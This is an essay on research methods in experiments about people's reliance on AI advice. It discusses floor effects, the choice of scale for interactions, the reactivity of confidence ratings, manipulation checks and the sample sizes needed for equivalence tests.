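Payment in Study 3 raised suspension from 31.7% to 40.7% without AI and from 1.7% to 7.8% with it. The two effects are similar in percentage points (9 and 6) but very different in odds, since payment multiplied the odds of suspension by about 1.5 without AI and 4.9 with it. A researcher who used odds could have reported that payment worked better when people had the AI, the opposite of the prediction. The 4.9 is imprecise, though, because 1.7% is only about 20 unanswered questions. In Study 2, payment multiplied the odds by about 1.3 in both groups.

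Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on a mentoring programme. Mentoring reduces the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The company keeps more staff by mentoring on-site workers, but the relative risk falls more among remote workers. Rohrer and Arslan think the right scale depends on the decision. For AI advice, an employer who wants to prevent as many wrong guesses as possible would use percentage points. A psychologist studying how payment changes people's inner willingness to guess might prefer log odds, which have no lower limit.

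Marcoccia and colleagues registered a linear regression on the share of unanswered questions, so their test was in percentage points. That choice could have produced the predicted result just because almost nobody with the AI was close to declining. Suppose payment multiplied the odds of declining by 1.5 in both groups. The rate of declining with the AI would then have risen from 1.7% to only about 2.5%, and the interaction would have been −8 points, as if the AI had weakened the effect of payment.

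This is a floor effect: scores cluster so near the lowest possible value that they can't show differences. It also distorts comparisons of the AI's own effect. AI access cut suspension by 16 points among unpaid people in Study 2 and by 41 points in Study 1b, but in both cases people with AI left only 1% to 3% of questions unanswered. The reductions differ almost entirely because people without AI declined to answer at different rates in the two studies.

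Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated experiments with floor and ceiling effects. Both could hide real interactions and bias the decisions of equivalence tests. They also recount a dispute over a study in which people judged moral offences less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference. The original researcher objected that so many people in the replication had given the highest rating that a difference could not show, although several reanalyses contradicted this. A pilot would have revealed the clustering before the main study.

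### Asking about confidence

Unpaid participants without AI left only 17% of questions unanswered in Study 2, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four experiments. Study 2 was the only one that asked for confidence ratings, which the researchers suspected encouraged guessing. This is plausible, because "How confident are you about your answer?" is an awkward question for someone who has just typed "I don't know". After seeing it once or twice, a participant may prefer to give an answer.

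The evidence comes from comparing separate experiments with different participants, though. Study 3 dropped the ratings and added reminders of the payment rule. Only paid participants saw the reminders, so they can't explain the difference among unpaid ones, but differences in who was recruited might. To find out whether the ratings were responsible, researchers would have to randomly assign people within one experiment to give ratings or not.

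In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people how much they liked 30 paintings. Those who also rated their confidence gave more extreme opinions (p = 0.046). But in another experiment, where participants estimated the age of the paintings, rating their confidence made their estimates less extreme.

The timing of the confidence question seems to matter too. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students judged which of two squares contained more dots. They were right 79% of the time with no confidence question and 80% when it came after their answer, but only 71% when they gave their answer and confidence in a single response. Study 2 asked for confidence after the answer, which looks safer, but a rating after one question can still affect the answer to the next.

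In some experiments, confidence ratings improved performance. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?* describes one in which they raised scores on a reasoning test, but its own three-year study of schoolchildren found no effect. The wording of the question may be partly responsible. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) traced the effect to the word "confident" and found that rephrasing the question removed it. Researchers could instead ask how likely the answer is to be right, which would also give them a probability to compare with accuracy.

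### An absent effect or a failed test

Even an equivalence test can mislead if the experiment was flawed. Lakens points out that a carelessly run study can make two groups look alike, so a claim that an effect is absent depends heavily on the researchers' competence. If a warning seems to make no difference to over-reliance, participants may not have read it, or the AI's mistakes may have been so obvious that nobody would have accepted them even without the warning. Researchers can rule out these explanations only if they planned to check for them.

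A manipulation check tests whether the treatment reached people. In Study 2, participants read the payment rule only once, and Marcoccia and colleagues worried that some participants had forgotten it. But paid participants asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid ones, so the payment had influenced them. In Study 3, which added reminders, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Forgetting the payment rule is therefore unlikely to explain the null results. The researchers could also have asked people at the end what a wrong answer had cost them.

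Payment had a clearer interaction with AI in an exploratory analysis of right answers. In Studies 3 and 4, payment raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points among people with the AI and hardly changed it among people without it. Pooling all three experiments as before gives an interaction of 4.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 8.0). The experiments could detect an effect of this size because right answers varied less from person to person than suspension did.

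Participants' attention is harder to judge here. The paper reports removing duplicate entries but does not report excluding anyone for inattention, and it counts blank answers and random typing as suspending judgment. A bored participant who skipped questions would therefore look like a careful one who admitted ignorance. Bored participants would probably ignore the payment too, which would shrink its effect and make any interaction harder to detect. An attention check before random assignment would identify them, and counting blanks separately from "I don't know" would show how much the blanks affect the results.

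The quality of the advice also needs checking. Marcoccia and colleagues published all 18 recorded answers, and two of them include a detail that is correct according to their answer key (a green turtle in one, a white uniform in the other). Someone who copied every suggestion would have got about 11% right on average. Unpaid participants with the AI got 7% to 11% in Studies 2 to 4, as we would expect if most of them copied most of the advice.

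### What wrong advice can't measure

The researchers made the advice wrong so that nobody could explain the fall in "I don't know" answers as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know the advice was wrong, which weakens this argument. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so a participant used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. The experiments do show how harmful that expectation is when the AI is unreliable.

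They also can't show whether people tell good advice from bad. If almost all the advice is wrong, rejecting all of it gives the best possible result, and under-reliance can hardly occur. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that suspension might not fall as far with an AI that is usually right. If it did, much of the fall would be a benefit, because people would correctly answer questions they would otherwise have left blank. An experiment could test this by mixing right and wrong advice and measuring suspension separately for each.

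But with mixed advice, each person sees fewer errors. Someone who sees three errors can only have an over-reliance rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Measures based on first disagreements, such as RAIR and RSR, use even less of the data. One analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 usable cases from 27 people. The sample was large enough to detect that the odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by 42% for each one-point increase in people's confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, but it would be too small to show that two displays were equivalent. If half of the cases came from each display and people adopted the AI's answer half the time, the 90% interval for the difference in adoption rates would extend at least 11 percentage points either way.

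Suppose people accept half of the AI's errors, and the correlation between one person's responses to different errors is 0.3. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new interface changes over-reliance by less than 5 points, researchers need about 900 people per group if each person sees three errors. They still need about 600 if each person sees 12, because showing each person more errors doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between people.
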